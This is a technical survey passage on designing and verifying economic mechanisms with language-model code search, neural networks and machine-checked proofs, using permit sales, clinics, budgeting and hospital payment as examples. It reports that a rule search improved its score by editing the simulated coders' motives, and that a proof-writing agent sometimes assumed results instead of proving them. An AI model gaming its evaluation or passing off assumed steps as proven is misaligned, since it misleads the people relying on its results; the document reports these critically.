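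With GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, the search began with simple functions such as v itself, tried combinations such as v − F(v)/f(v), and reached the correct formula after about 200 rounds. Some runs then moved on to a different function that scored slightly higher on the 3,000 simulated cases. Myerson proved that no strategy-proof auction can earn more on average in this setting than one using the correct formula, so the extra revenue came from chance features of those cases. A candidate that beats a proven maximum is a clear sign of this kind of *overfitting*. When no maximum is known, the proposer can check for overfitting by rescoring the top-scoring candidate on fresh cases.

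The other two tests used problems without such a neat answer. One was about refunding VCG payments when nobody should keep the money, as might happen if the four firms owned the loading bays together. Each firm's refund must not depend on its own bid, and the total must never exceed what the auction collected, so the rule may refund only some of the money. An existing rule for two items and four bidders pays each bidder half of the lowest bid among the other three. Under this rule, the loading-bay firms would get back 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 2.5, or 7 of the 10 they paid. The last test was an auction of one item to two bidders with correlated values.

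| Test | Existing rule | Language model | Language model imitating a network | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average refund, four bidders and two items | 0.4935 | 0.5838 | 0.5917 | 0.6254 |
| Average revenue, two correlated bidders | 0.3857 | 0.3857 | 0.3857 | 0.3878 |

The bidders' values in the refund test were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the auction collected 0.8 on average. The existing rule returned about 62 percent of that, the language model's rule 73 percent and the network 78 percent. Both improve on the existing rule, but the comparison leaves out the refund rules in Guo and Conitzer's 2010 paper, which are optimal on average. With correlated bidders, the language model only matched an adapted version of Myerson's auction, and the network's lead of about half a percent may be partly due to leftover regret.

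Liu and colleagues acknowledge that repairs reduce performance, but they did not separately measure the loss, which can be large. Suppose a generated function refunds each firm half of the middle bid among the other three. At bids of 10, 6, 5 and 3, the refunds are 2.5, 2.5, 3 and 3, a total of 11, but the auction has collected only 10. Cutting each refund by 0.25 would remove the deficit, but the size of the cut would then depend on each firm's own bid, which gives firms a reason to misreport. The repair therefore cuts each firm's refund by the largest amount that any bid of its own could have required. If bids can't exceed 10, the cuts are 0.5, 1.25, 1 and 1, and the firms get back 7.25. That is only slightly more than the 7 they get from the existing rule, even though the refunds totaled 11 before the repair.

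### Locating facilities and dividing a budget

Thach, Liu and Chan's group have used similar searches without a repair step. *Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design* (Thach, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes their system LLMMech, which places facilities such as clinics along a line. Residents report where they live, each wants a clinic close by, and there are no payments. With one clinic and equal weights, putting it at the middle resident's location is strategy-proof, whereas putting it at the average location gives residents a reason to exaggerate. Good strategy-proof rules are much harder to find when there are several clinics.

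LLMMech scores each candidate rule by the average distance to the nearest clinic and adds a penalty of 1 if the regret on a sample of misreports exceeds a small threshold. Distances never exceed 1, so a rule that fails this test can't score better than one that passes. The sample contains 1,000 sets of locations with ten misreports per resident, so many possible misreports go untested. When the search stalls, a second loop prompts the language model to write new instructions for itself.

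The baselines included the best fixed location, the best dictatorial rule (one chosen resident decides), the best percentile rule (each clinic goes to a fixed position in the order of residents), RegretNet, and MoulinNet, a neural network that can represent only strategy-proof rules. For two clinics and five residents spread evenly along the line, one of whom counted five times as much as the others, LLMMech's average distance was 0.0524, compared with 0.0538 for MoulinNet, 0.0632 for RegretNet and 0.0812 for the percentile rule. LLMMech's margin over MoulinNet was about 3 percent in this setting and 31 percent with four clinics, but MoulinNet did better in some other settings.

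Some of the most impressive scores are suspect. When the residents' locations followed a bell curve, LLMMech scored 0.02303 with two clinics, the same as the best rule that ignores incentives. Its measured regret was 0.00404, about 18 percent of the average distance. It seems likely that the model wrote that same rule and that its regret was low enough to pass the threshold. In a separate set of tests, Thach and colleagues set the threshold to zero, and LLMMech still generally beat the baselines.

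They also found a fault by reading the code of the two-clinic rule, which splits the residents into a left half and a right half and puts a clinic at the weighted middle of each. The rule is strategy-proof with the experiment's five residents, but not with six residents and different weights. In their example, a resident at 10/13 has a clinic 2/13 away. If the resident claims to live just beyond 11/13, the rule counts them in the right half and puts the clinic just over 1/13 away. The language model's summary described the rule as a hybrid of clustering and optimisation, which would not have helped anyone find the problem, so reviewers should read the code and not rely on the description.

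LLMRule handles participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. Thach, Sha and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules*, tested it on 617 real votes from the United States, Canada, Poland and the Netherlands. The language model (GPT-4o mini) writes a function that gives each project a priority, and fixed code funds projects in that order as long as the money lasts. One of the resulting rules is short enough to work out by hand:

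priority = √(share of voters who approve) / (1 + cost / budget)

A project that 64 percent of voters approve and that costs 60 percent of the budget scores √0.64 / (1 + 0.6) = 0.5. A project with 36 percent approval that costs 10 percent of the budget scores √0.36 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.55, so it ranks first. The usual greedy rule, which ranks projects by approval alone, would reverse the order.

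The score is the voters' total satisfaction as a share of the maximum possible, minus 1 if the result falls below a fairness threshold. The fairness measure covers groups of voters who agree on certain projects and are large enough that their share of the budget would pay for them. If 300 of 1,000 voters all approve a playground that costs 30 percent of the budget, each of them deserves at least as much satisfaction as the playground would bring. The measure is the fraction of deserved satisfaction that the worst-off member of each group gets (capped at 1), averaged over the groups.

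The table below gives the results for 225 votes with at least 1,000 voters each. A voter's satisfaction is the money spent on projects that the voter approves. The researchers developed the rules on 74 smaller votes in the United States. The Method of Equal Shares, one of the best-known fair rules, divides the budget equally among the voters and funds a project when its supporters can pay for it together. The version in the table also spends any money left over.

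| Rule | Satisfaction | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy by approval | 0.971 | 0.686 |
| Equal Shares, with leftovers spent | 0.797 | 0.927 |
| LLMRule | 0.814 | 0.901 |

LLMRule scores 0.017 higher than Equal Shares on satisfaction and 0.026 lower on fairness, so which is better depends on the city's priorities. On smaller votes from the other countries, LLMRule scored slightly higher on both. Its advantage mostly disappears when satisfaction is measured by the number of approved projects instead of their cost. The ordinary greedy rule then scores 0.984 for satisfaction and 0.967 for fairness, against 0.986 and 0.941 for LLMRule. The score also includes no penalty for regret. A city using such a rule would have to test separately whether voters could gain by withholding approval from projects likely to pass anyway.

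More recent work extends code search to other kinds of rules. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) evolves readable codes of conduct for groups of AI agents. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026) applies the same approach to hospital policies (see "Finding unintended incentives").

### Choosing a method

| Method | Strategy-proof? | Main limit on size | What the approver receives | What people must supply |
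|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program | Yes, for the listed values | Number of combinations of reports | A table | Possible values and their probabilities |
| RegretNet | Approximately | Training time | A network | Sample values and training settings |
| GemNet | Yes | Making the menus compatible | A network that writes menus | Sample values and a price adjustment |
| Code with a repair | Yes, up to the step size | Repairing and scoring each candidate | A few lines of code | A blank function, a repair and a score |
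| Code with a regret penalty | Only on the cases tried | Scoring each candidate | A few lines of code | A blank function, sample misreports and a score |

The linear program is the natural choice for a small problem, because no strategy-proof rule for the listed values can score higher. It is also a useful benchmark for larger problems. The transport office could solve a coarse version of its sale, with only a few possible values per firm, and see how far a candidate from another method falls short. When participants bid on several different items, a menu network offers the best guarantee at a workable scale. If people have to understand the rule before they approve it, I expect code with a repair to be worth a small loss in revenue, which was about half a percent on the correlated-bidder test.

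Some problems need no search. If the four firms' values are independent and the city can estimate their distributions, Myerson's formula gives the revenue-maximising sale. A search becomes useful when the brief adds requirements the formula doesn't cover, such as selling both permits every time.

Code generation works best where economists have already done most of the theory. The repair for single-item auctions, for example, relies on Myerson's result. Where no such result exists, Liu and colleagues note that designers can usually fall back on a crude repair, such as selling nothing whenever a function breaks a constraint. But a rule that sells nothing earns nothing, so it gives the search little information. Neural networks need expert attention during training. RegretNet performed poorly on facility location at first, so Thach and colleagues gave it 25 times as many samples and tuned its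 settings, but it still performed worse than their system.

Lotfi, Alabbasi and Alhussein (2024), in *Rethinking Strategic Mechanism Design In The Age Of Large Language Models*, would go further and have language models in telecoms networks choose the type of mechanism, formulate it and write the code. They distinguish a semi-automated version, in which a person validates the output, from one that runs without people. The paper sets out a programme and its obstacles. One of its sample criteria illustrates why validation takes expertise. It would mark an answer about an auction as incorrect for discussing an equilibrium, although economists routinely analyse auctions by working out their equilibria.

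### Invention or recall

A system that rediscovers Myerson's formula may have derived it or recalled it from its training data. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, which of these happened apparently depended on the model. GPT-3.5-Turbo found the formula gradually over 200 rounds. Stronger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, produced it in the first or second round and cited Myerson when asked for an explanation. When the researchers deleted the prompt's opening sentence, which told the model it was an expert in mechanism design, GPT-4o no longer produced the formula immediately and instead searched step by step, much as GPT-3.5-Turbo had.

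Even the slow search had help from its prompt, which supplied F and f as ready-made functions and limited the answer to five lines, leaving far fewer formulas to try. In further runs, the researchers added hints, such as that v should appear as a separate term. They concede that some of their instructions were too deliberate because they already knew the answer.

The refund problem is better evidence of invention. The search found the existing rule in round 65, while imitating a network, and then found rules that returned more money. These rules combined familiar ingredients, such as the median and the harmonic mean of the other bids, with coefficients that the search adjusted. This can reasonably be called invention, since much human design work also consists of combining and adjusting familiar ingredients. Training data still seems to shape what the models try, since they often used functions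 that are common in AI programming but rare in economics, such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve.

Two recent papers suggest a similar division of labour. *A New Lower Bound for the Random Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026) used an AI-guided search to establish a new fact about a known rule for trade between one buyer and one seller. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) used AI-guided search to design algorithms that learn to play games. The original algorithms competed well with ones designed by human experts across 18 games. The researchers then simplified them considerably, and the simpler versions did as well or better on new games. They conclude that the search is most useful for proposing combinations that people then test and simplify, although they examined only a single run.

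A council is often better served when the system recalls a known rule than when it derives a new one, because a known rule comes with proofs and a record of use. But a system that rediscovers a known rule may only be recalling it, so the rediscovery is weak evidence that the system can handle an unsolved problem. A fairer test would change the problem so that the known rule is no longer the best answer, then check whether the system still proposes it.

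Open-ended theory is harder still. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) applied three procedures for doing economic theory with language models to the same problem, how to use prices to deter manipulation of course grades. Each procedure produced a different mechanism, though two independently arrived at the same measure of the harm that manipulation does to others. None proved a hard new theorem, and the most polished of the three outputs had the least verification.

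## Checking that a rule has the properties claimed for it

A proposer normally submits a candidate rule with a claim about it, most often that the rule is strategy-proof. A checker can try false reports at random, search for profitable ones, calculate the most a participant could gain by reporting falsely, or prove that no participant can gain this way. These checks differ in how many false reports and how many sets of participants' values they cover.

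| Check | False reports covered | Sets of values covered |
|---|---|---|
| Random tests | A sample | A sample |
| Directed search | Those the search reaches | A sample |
| Certified bound on regret | All | Usually a sample |
| Formal proof | All | All that fit the proof's assumptions |

Running the checks in this order makes sense because the later ones take more work and a single profitable false report refutes the claim.

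### Random tests

A random test draws a set of values, picks a participant and a false report, and compares what the participant gets from that report with what it would get by reporting honestly. This quickly exposes a rule that often rewards lying. Under the pay-your-bid rule, with the other firms bidding 6, 5 and 3, the firm that values a permit at 10 gains from any bid between 5 and 10. That range covers half of the bids it could make, so ten random bids would all fall outside it only about once in 1,000 tries.

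Rare faults are much harder to find. Suppose firms may bid up to 10 in steps of 0.001, and a mistake in the software gives a free permit to any firm that bids exactly 7.777. Only about one false bid in 10,000 reveals the mistake. If a fault shows up in a share p of cases, the probability that n independent tests all miss it is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects 1 in 10,000 cases, 1,000 tests will miss it about 90 percent of the time, and the checker needs about 30,000 tests to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. After n tests with no failures, the checker can be 95 percent confident that the fault affects fewer than about 3/n of cases, so after 1,000 clean tests a fault could still affect up to about 3 in 1,000 cases.

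A fault that is rare in tests can also be common in use. Testers draw bids at random, but a firm that learns that a bid of 7.777 triggers the fault will bid it in every sale. Testing also can't find a fault that lies outside the range sampled, however many tests are run. The fault that Thach and colleagues found in their two-clinic rule appeared with six residents, but their experiment always had five.

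### Directed search

A directed search uses the result of each trial to choose the next one. The usual method for neural networks is *gradient ascent*, which starts from some bid, works out which small change would raise the bidder's gain fastest, makes that change and repeats. Under the pay-your-bid rule, a search that starts from the honest bid of 10 lowers the bid to just above 5, because each reduction raises the firm's gain. A search that starts from 4 stays there, because the firm loses at 4 and at every bid near it. The free permit at 7.777 is equally hard to reach, because the gains from neighbouring bids don't indicate that it is there.

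In *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) measured how much such a search misses. They trained modified versions of RegretNet, the neural-network method described under "Generating candidate rules", for one or two bidders and two items, and gave the search 1,000 steps per test. On average, it found only about 60 to 80 percent of the true regret. In one two-bidder auction, the first bidder's average regret was 0.006 according to the search and 0.011 by exact calculation. The search and exact averages come from different random samples of values, so the percentages are approximate, but the search fell short in every auction they tested.

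### Certified bounds

To get the exact figure, Curry and colleagues translated the network into a set of inequalities and had an optimisation program find the best possible false bid. This works because most of the network consists of simple units. Each one computes a weighted sum, y, and its output, x, is either y or zero, whichever is larger. Four inequalities and a variable d, which must be 0 or 1, reproduce a unit exactly:

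x ≥ 0,  x ≥ y,  x ≤ U × d,  x ≤ y − L × (1 − d)

U and L are the highest and lowest values y can take. If d is 1, the second and fourth inequalities force x to equal y. If d is 0, the first and third force x to equal 0. The program combines these conditions for all the units, holds the other bidders' bids fixed and looks for the bid that gives the remaining bidder the largest gain. It can rule out whole ranges of bids at once, so its answer is the maximum over all bids.

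RegretNet did not fit this form, so Curry and colleagues replaced two of its smooth functions with functions made of straight segments. The payment formula, which never overcharges an honest bidder, was harder to handle because it multiplies unknowns together. Certificates for the one-bidder auction took 7 seconds on average with the formula and 0.03 seconds without it. When the researchers replaced the formula with a penalty in training, the auctions overcharged bidders in about 5 percent of cases, though by tiny amounts.

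Average regret was usually below 1 percent of the most that a bidder could gain, but it was several times higher than average for a few sets of values. A strategic bidder would look for those cases, which are not visible in the average. Revenue also showed that the trained auctions were not strategy-proof. They earned between 0.568 and 0.593 in the one-bidder setting, where a strategy-proof auction can earn at most 0.55, and this was possible only because some regret remained.

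Each certificate covers one bidder at one set of values. Curry and colleagues calculated certificates for 1,000 random sets in their main experiments, so the arithmetic for random tests applies here too, but to values instead of false bids. With two bidders and three items, a certificate took 161 seconds on average on a desktop computer. A 95 percent chance of finding a problem that occurs in 1 of 10,000 sets requires certifying 30,000 sets for one bidder, which would take about eight weeks at that speed.

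Guo and colleagues test a whole single-item auction at once, using an optimisation program that treats every bid as an unknown and searches for a winner who would lose the item by raising their bid. If it finds none, the allocation is monotone for every possible set of bids. With five bidders, the program solves 25 separate problems, because each of the five possible winners could lose the item to any of four rivals or the seller could keep it. For networks with two layers of 50 units each, this took between 21 and 100 minutes per auction.

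They also suggest checking other rules by training a small network to imitate them and then verifying the network. This certifies the network but not the rule it imitates. In their experiments, most of the networks were monotone even though the allocation they imitated rarely was, because the networks were too small to copy its irregularities. A city could still safely adopt a verified network in place of the original rule.

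### A proof for the loading-bay sale

A formal proof can cover every set of values because its steps hold for arbitrary values. The highest-losing-bid rule is simple enough to prove strategy-proof by hand.

For any firm, let v be its value for a permit and c be the second-highest bid among the other firms. In the loading-bay sale, c is 5 for the two firms that value a permit at 10 and 6, and 6 for the other two.

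1. The firm wins if it bids more than c, because at most one other firm can then have bid higher. It loses if it bids less than c, because at least two others have bid higher. *Assumption: at least three firms bid, and each makes one bid for one permit.*
2. If the firm wins, it pays c. The other winner is its highest-bidding rival, so the highest losing bid is the second-highest among its rivals, which is c. The firm's own bid plays no part in this price. *Assumption: the firm's bid has no effect on what the others bid.*
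3. The firm gains v − c if it wins and 0 if it loses. *Assumption: the firm knows what a permit is worth to it, can pay that much, and cares only about its own permit and payment in this sale.*
4. If v is above c, an honest bid wins and gains v − c, which is positive. Any other bid either wins at the same price or loses and gains nothing.
5. If v is below c, an honest bid loses and gains 0. Any other bid either loses as well or wins at a price above v.
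6. If v equals c, the firm gains 0 whether it wins or loses, so its bid makes no difference. *Assumption: a tie-breaking rule may decide who wins, but it never changes the price.*

These cases cover every possible v, and c could be any number, so no false bid ever beats an honest one.

### Proofs that a computer checks

It is easy to leave out one of these assumptions on paper. Lange, Caminati and colleagues (2013) found this when they prepared Vickrey's theorem on the second-price auction for *theorem provers*, programs that check formal proofs or search for them, in *A Qualitative Comparison of the Suitability of Four Theorem Provers for Basic Auction Theory*. The summary they started from states the theorem in two sentences and proves it in six. Their expanded version needed nine definitions and a proof with four cases, depending on whether the bidder wins with its honest bid and whether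 it wins with the alternative bid.

In Isabelle, one of the provers they compared, they had to add three more definitions and seven auxiliary results. They also had to decide what happens when there is only one bidder and therefore no second-highest bid, which they say the standard literature largely overlooks. The permit sale has the same problem when only two firms turn up. The city could set the price at zero or cancel the sale, but it has to specify which in the rules.

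Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016) automated more of the work in *Computer-aided Verification in Mechanism Design*. They treat honesty as a comparison between two runs of a program that calculates a participant's gain. The participant reports its true value in the first run and anything it likes in the second, while everything else stays the same. If the first result is always at least as high as the second, lying never increases the participant's gain.

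The researchers write the mechanism in HOARe², a programming language designed for comparing two runs of a program, and add notes that state the property they want to prove and some intermediate facts. The software uses these to generate a list of logical conditions that together imply the property. Automatic solvers prove most of the conditions, and the researchers prove the rest themselves with the theorem provers EasyCrypt and Coq.

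Their main example was a construction by Hartline, Kleinberg and Malekian that can turn any algorithm for choosing outcomes into a mechanism where honesty is best on average, given the known distribution of the other participants' values, which is a weaker property than strategy-proofness. The construction mixes each participant's report with random draws from the distribution, draws a second group of the same size as substitutes, and pairs the two groups through a VCG auction. The algorithm then receives the substitute paired with the participant's report.

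The proof has two parts. First, the substitutes follow the same distribution as honest reports, so the construction correctly predicts what each substitute would be worth to the participant. Second, the VCG auction gives the participant no reason to lie about those values. Barthe and colleagues therefore had to verify this property of VCG auctions, which they say nobody had done formally before. Since the construction accepts any algorithm, one proof covers every mechanism built with it.

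For a public sale, the main advantage of a machine-checkable proof is that only the designer has to construct it. A firm that distrusts the city can run the proof checker itself without having to follow the argument.

Caminati, Kerber, Lange and Rowat used Isabelle to describe the combinatorial Vickrey auction, a VCG auction in which participants can bid on bundles of items. According to Barthe and colleagues, they proved that the specification is sound in basic respects, such as dividing the items properly among the bidders and never setting a negative price, and their framework automatically generated executable code from it. However, Caminati and colleagues proved nothing about incentives. A city would want its software to be generated from the same specification that the incentive proof covers.

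### When an AI writes the proof

Writing formal proofs is slow and takes rare skills, but AI systems have recently become good at it. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a library of economics and computer science papers that a language model has translated into Lean, a widely used language for formal proofs. By July 2026, the library covered 20 papers completely and four partly, in almost a million lines of code. Garg reports that he wrote none of the Lean code himself.

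The user gives an AI agent a paper. The agent extracts the definitions and theorems, maps which results depend on which, and writes the statements and proofs in Lean. Lean's compiler rejects any step that doesn't follow, and the agent revises the code until it passes. Results that other papers might need go into a shared library. Processing one paper uses about a week's allowance on a $200-a-month subscription.

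One of the partly finished papers is a 2002 article on auctions for bundles of items. Lean has checked that two auctions in it are strategy-proof, the VCG auction and a faster one for bidders who each want one particular bundle. A result on how hard it is to compute the best allocation is still missing because the library doesn't yet contain the necessary theory.

The compiler confirms that the proof establishes the Lean statement, but it doesn't check whether the Lean statement matches the paper. Garg says errors are most common here. The agent sometimes assumed an intermediate result instead of proving it. In the loading-bay proof, the equivalent would be to assume in step 2 that a firm's bid can't change its price. The rest of the proof would be correct, but the most important point would be unproven.

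To catch such errors, the agent puts the paper's definitions and theorem statements into a short separate file. A language model that hasn't seen the paper translates each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematical notation, and a second model decides whether the translation is equivalent to the paper's statement. A further audit checks whether the statements fit together, because early versions of the process approved each one separately and missed inconsistencies between them.

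Garg includes the reports for three papers as samples. The AI judge found mismatches in 3 of 27 statements in a paper on rating systems, 12 of 48 in one on fair division and 8 of 39 in the auction paper. The reports disclose all 23 and class them as conditional. In the rating paper, for example, a theorem states that a certain variance strictly decreases, but it can't when a product's probability of a good rating is exactly 0 or 1, because it is already zero. The formal version adds the missing condition. Missing theory about computing time accounts for much of the shortfall in the fair-division and auction papers. Both papers are among the four unfinished ones, so the overall rate of one in five is probably not typical.

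The mismatches that the judge misses are more worrying. The same kind of AI agent writes the Lean code and judges the translation, and Garg warns that the two may make the same mistakes. A human reviewer would be a more independent check, so Garg built a dashboard that shows each original statement next to its Lean version for a person to approve or reject the match. So far, people have reviewed 10 of the 865 statements in the 24 papers, all of them among the 27 in the rating paper.

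This sign-off means only that a person thinks the two statements match. Lean checks the proof, and the sign-off doesn't cover the definitions in the shared library. The reviewer marked two of the ten statements as uncertain because they relied on library definitions, such as the one for a convex function, that someone would have to check separately. Garg admits that he can't readily tell whether the library's definition of one standard algorithm is right. He considers it an open question whether AI review is good enough for checking conference submissions, and says it may not be for high-stakes uses. A rule that a city is about to put into force seems closer to a high-stakes use.

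### What a correct proof can miss

A correct proof can establish the wrong statement. Suppose a formal file is meant to define a "truthful" auction as a strategy-proof one, but the definition requires only voluntary participation, meaning that an honest bidder never ends up worse off than by staying away. A computer could then prove that the pay-your-bid rule is truthful, since an honest winner pays exactly what the permit is worth to it.

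A statement can also be empty. Suppose a theorem covers only sales of two permits to two firms in which both permits sell and one firm gets none. It would hold for any rule, because no such sale exists. The checker can catch both errors with simple tests. It should apply the formal definition to a rule known to be bad, such as pay-your-bid, and make sure the proof fails. It should also construct at least one example that meets all the theorem's assumptions.

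Software may not match the rule whose properties were proved. Lange and colleagues remark that people working on auctions typically don't consider verifying the code. If the city's software sorts bids as text instead of numbers, for example, it ranks 10 below 3, because it compares the first digit. With honest bids of 10, 6, 5 and 3, the permits go to the firms that bid 6 and 5, at a price of 3. The firm that values a permit at 10 gets nothing, although it would have won by bidding 9. Tests with only bids below 10 would not reveal the error, and the proof of the rule would still be correct. Generating the software from the verified text, as in the Isabelle project, prevents this kind of mismatch. An easier safeguard is to have someone else write a second program from the published rule and compare the two results for every sale.

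The assumptions may also be false in practice. The one-permit assumption fails if one owner controls two of the firms (see "Finding unintended incentives"). Step 3 assumes that a firm cares only about the current sale, but the city sells permits twice a year. Suppose the city sets the minimum price for the quiet season at half the highest bid from the busy season. If the firm with the highest values honestly bids 10 in the busy season, it pays 5 and gains 5. In the quiet season it values a permit at 8, pays the minimum of 5, and gains 3. If it bids 6 in the busy season instead, it still wins at a price of 5, but the quiet-season minimum falls to 3 and its gain in that season rises to 5. Lying earns it 2 more over the year, even though each sale on its own is strategy-proof.

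### What a person still has to read

Formal proof reduces the reading to a manageable amount. In Garg's version of the fair-division paper, the file of definitions and statements has 303 lines, while the code for the whole paper has 80,496. For a rule like the permit sale, someone has to read the following before relying on a proof:

- The formal statement of each property, next to the sentence in the proposal that it is supposed to support.
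- Every definition that the statement uses, including those that come from a shared library.
- Every assumption, including any result that the proof takes as given and any placeholder that lets the file compile without a proof.
- The record that connects the verified rule to the software that will run the sale, including how it handles ties, rounding and too few bidders.
- The evidence that the assumptions hold for these participants, such as who owns each firm and what else the city does with the bids.

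The first three items need a reader who knows the formal language and ideally does not work for the proposer. The last needs someone who knows the local firms, and expertise in Lean can't replace that knowledge. If a city can't find someone to read the formal text, a one-page proof like the one above and an exhaustive test on whole-number bids would probably justify more confidence than a formal file nobody has read.

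## Finding unintended incentives

The proof for the loading-bay sale assumes that each firm makes one bid for one permit. Suppose that the firms that value a permit at 10 and 6 have the same owner. If both bid honestly, they win at a price of 5 each, and the owner makes 16 − 10 = 6. If the second firm doesn't bid, the remaining bids are 10, 5 and 3. The owner then wins one permit at a price of 3 and makes 7.

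The city's revenue falls from 10 to 6, and the permits go to firms that value them at 15 in total instead of 16. Nobody has broken a rule, because no rule requires a firm to bid. A strategy that follows the text of a rule but defeats its purpose is a *loophole*. The extra 1 the owner makes is an *unintended incentive*, a reward under the rules for behaviour that defeats their purpose.

### One owner, two firms

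The owner profits from withholding its second bid when it saves more on the first permit than it would have made on the second. In the busy season, withholding lowers the price of the first permit from 5 to 3, which saves the owner 2, and the second permit would have made it only 6 − 5 = 1. In the quiet season, when the values are 8, 3, 2 and 1, the owner saves 1 and gives up 1, so it gains nothing by withholding. A checker who tested only quiet-season values would therefore miss the problem.

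VCG payments restore the incentive to bid honestly if the city treats the owner as one participant. Without the owner, the other two firms would get both permits, which are worth 5 + 3 = 8 to them. The owner therefore pays 8 for both permits and makes 16 − 8 = 8. If the owner drops the second bid, the firm that values a permit at 5 gets one, so the owner pays 8 − 5 = 3 and makes 7. If everyone bids honestly, the city collects 8, which is less than the 10 it expected but more than the 6 it would get if the owner held back.

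This works only if the city knows which firms share an owner. If it calculates the payments firm by firm, each permit costs 5 again and the owner does better by withholding a bid. In this example the owner would want to declare the link, since it makes 8 by doing so and at most 7 otherwise. But two independent firms can make a similar deal and have no link to declare. If the firm with a value of 6 doesn't bid, it loses 1 and the firm with a value of 10 gains 2, so a side payment of 1.5 leaves each 0.5 better off.

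Simpler repairs also have drawbacks. If the city allows one permit per owner, the owner's better firm and the firm that bids 5 win at a price of 3, so the city gets the same revenue of 6 it was trying to avoid. A minimum price of 4.5 removes the incentive in the busy season, because an owner who drops a bid then makes only 5.5. But in the quiet season only one firm values a permit at more than 4.5, so a bay stays empty.

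### Scoring hospital rules after providers adapt

Hospitals have many more ways to respond to a rule than firms in a permit sale. Payers often give a hospital a fixed amount per case, depending on its category, with more for complex cases. The hospital can then earn more by *up-coding*, or recording a patient in a better-paid category than the illness justifies. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* cites the economist Leemore Dafny, who found in 2005 that when prices changed under Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, hospitals re-coded patients rather than treating more of them.

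The paper introduces Medi-Sim, a simulated hospital in which care providers can respond to the rules through five channels:

- *Coding*: they choose which billing category to report.
- *Selection*: they choose which kinds of patient to accept.
- *Delay*: they leave unattractive patients waiting.
- *Effort*: they decide how intensively to treat each patient.
- *Triage*: they accept, defer or reject each case and decide whether to request a bed.

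In each period, patients arrive with a true level of complexity, and a coder reports a category for each. Care teams then decide whom to treat and how. The simulator pays the hospital according to the reported categories, applies any audit penalties and shares out bonuses. Funds, queues and reputation carry over to the next period. A rule's score is based on the whole run, so it reflects how providers responded to the rule.

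Each care team acts on a formula for its own benefit:

benefit = α × (revenue − cost) + β × health + θ × bonus − ν × (overload)²

Here α and β measure how much the team cares about money and patients' health, respectively. The hospital sets both through its incentives. The weight on the bonus is θ, and ν sets how fast fatigue grows once the team has more work than it can handle.

The coder uses a similar formula. For a category that pays ΔR more than the true one, the score is:

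score = (α × γ − p × λ) × ΔR − e

The constant γ scales the temptation, p is the chance that an audit catches the exaggeration, λ is the penalty as a multiple of the extra payment, and e is an ethical cost that grows with the exaggeration. Reporting the true category scores zero. In an invented example with α at 0.8, γ at 1, λ at 3, ΔR at 10 and e at 2, up-coding scores 3 when the chance of being caught is 10 percent, so the coder exaggerates. At 25 percent, it scores −1.5 and the coder reports honestly.

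The researchers ran the hospital under 121 combinations of α and β, with 30 runs of 200 periods for each. These four show the main patterns:

| Incentives | α | β | Up-coding | Complex patients rejected | Simple patients rejected | Final funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4% | 54.2% | 30.1% | 23 |
| Profit-driven | 0.8 | 0.2 | 22.6% | 18.2% | 0.0% | 5,452 |
| Quality-driven | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.7% | 2.6% | 7.8% | 15 |
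| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8.0% | 15.7% | 0.2% | 3,487 |

In the balanced setting, teams still delayed 29 percent of complex patients, compared with 1 percent of simple ones. The performance score that determined bonuses was also negatively correlated with patients' true health (−0.66). The score deducts points for cost, waiting and rejections, so a team can raise it by avoiding the patients who most need care.

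### When an audit moves the problem

When the researchers raised the probability of an audit in the balanced setting, up-coding fell from 63.6 percent to 0.1 percent, but selection of easy patients more than doubled. The researchers use the term *pressure migration* for this effect, in which closing one way of gaming a rule moves the gaming to another. It probably happened because up-coding had helped to pay for expensive patients, and once it stopped, turning those patients away was the easiest way left to protect the margin. An official who tracked only billing errors would have missed the increase in patient selection and judged the audit a success.

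Two other levers had similar side effects. Larger bonuses strengthened the incentive to raise the flawed performance score, and the score's correlation with true health went from −0.45 with no bonus pool to −0.84 with the largest. Making more capacity flexible, such as by letting beds move between teams, raised the average wait from 1.88 to 2.23 periods when the hospital gave that capacity to the teams with the best scores. When the hospital ignored the scores, the average wait was 1.88 periods at both the lowest and highest levels of flexible capacity tested. The total number of places was the same throughout, so the longer waits came from the rule for sharing them.

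### What the searched hospital rule achieved

The researchers then had a language model search for better rules, written as short assignments that an auditor can read line by line. The search started from a library of nine hand-written rule sets and ran for 200 rounds. A candidate's fitness was its average return, minus penalties for unsafe or distorted behaviour and for results that varied between runs. The main objective combined the hospital's funds and its reputation. The table shows results on test runs not used in the search.

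| Rule set | Up-coding | Patients rejected | Average wait | Final funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-oriented baseline | 75.8% | 6.8% | 1.78 | 7,288 |
| Best rule in the starting library | 0.0% | 5.8% | 1.67 | 5,446 |
| Rule found by the search | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.73 | 5,481 |

Compared with the profit-oriented baseline, the rule found by the search removed up-coding, halved rejections and kept 75 percent of the funds. But the best rule in the starting library had already removed up-coding. The search reduced rejections further but made waits slightly longer. When the library contained only a neutral rule, the search found nothing better.

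The way the searched program removes up-coding is also a problem, because the search could edit parts of the formulas that drive the simulated providers as well as the hospital's rules. In the winning program, the coder's own formula subtracts 100 points from any category that overstates a patient's complexity by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. According to the researchers, this term brings up-coding to exactly zero. A real hospital can't rewrite its coders' motives, though it could install software that blocks exaggerated codes. That software would need each patient's true complexity as an input, and up-coding is hard to prevent because the payer doesn't have that information.

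The result is therefore better evidence about the objective than about the rule. When the researchers made profit the only objective, with no penalty for unsafe behaviour, the search increased up-coding from 75.8 to 80.7 percent. In a longer, 300-round search with the mixed objective, pressure also shifted from delays to rejections. As the fitness score improved, the gap between delays for complex and simple patients narrowed from 0.33 to 0.24, while rejections rose from 2.2 to 4.9 percent.

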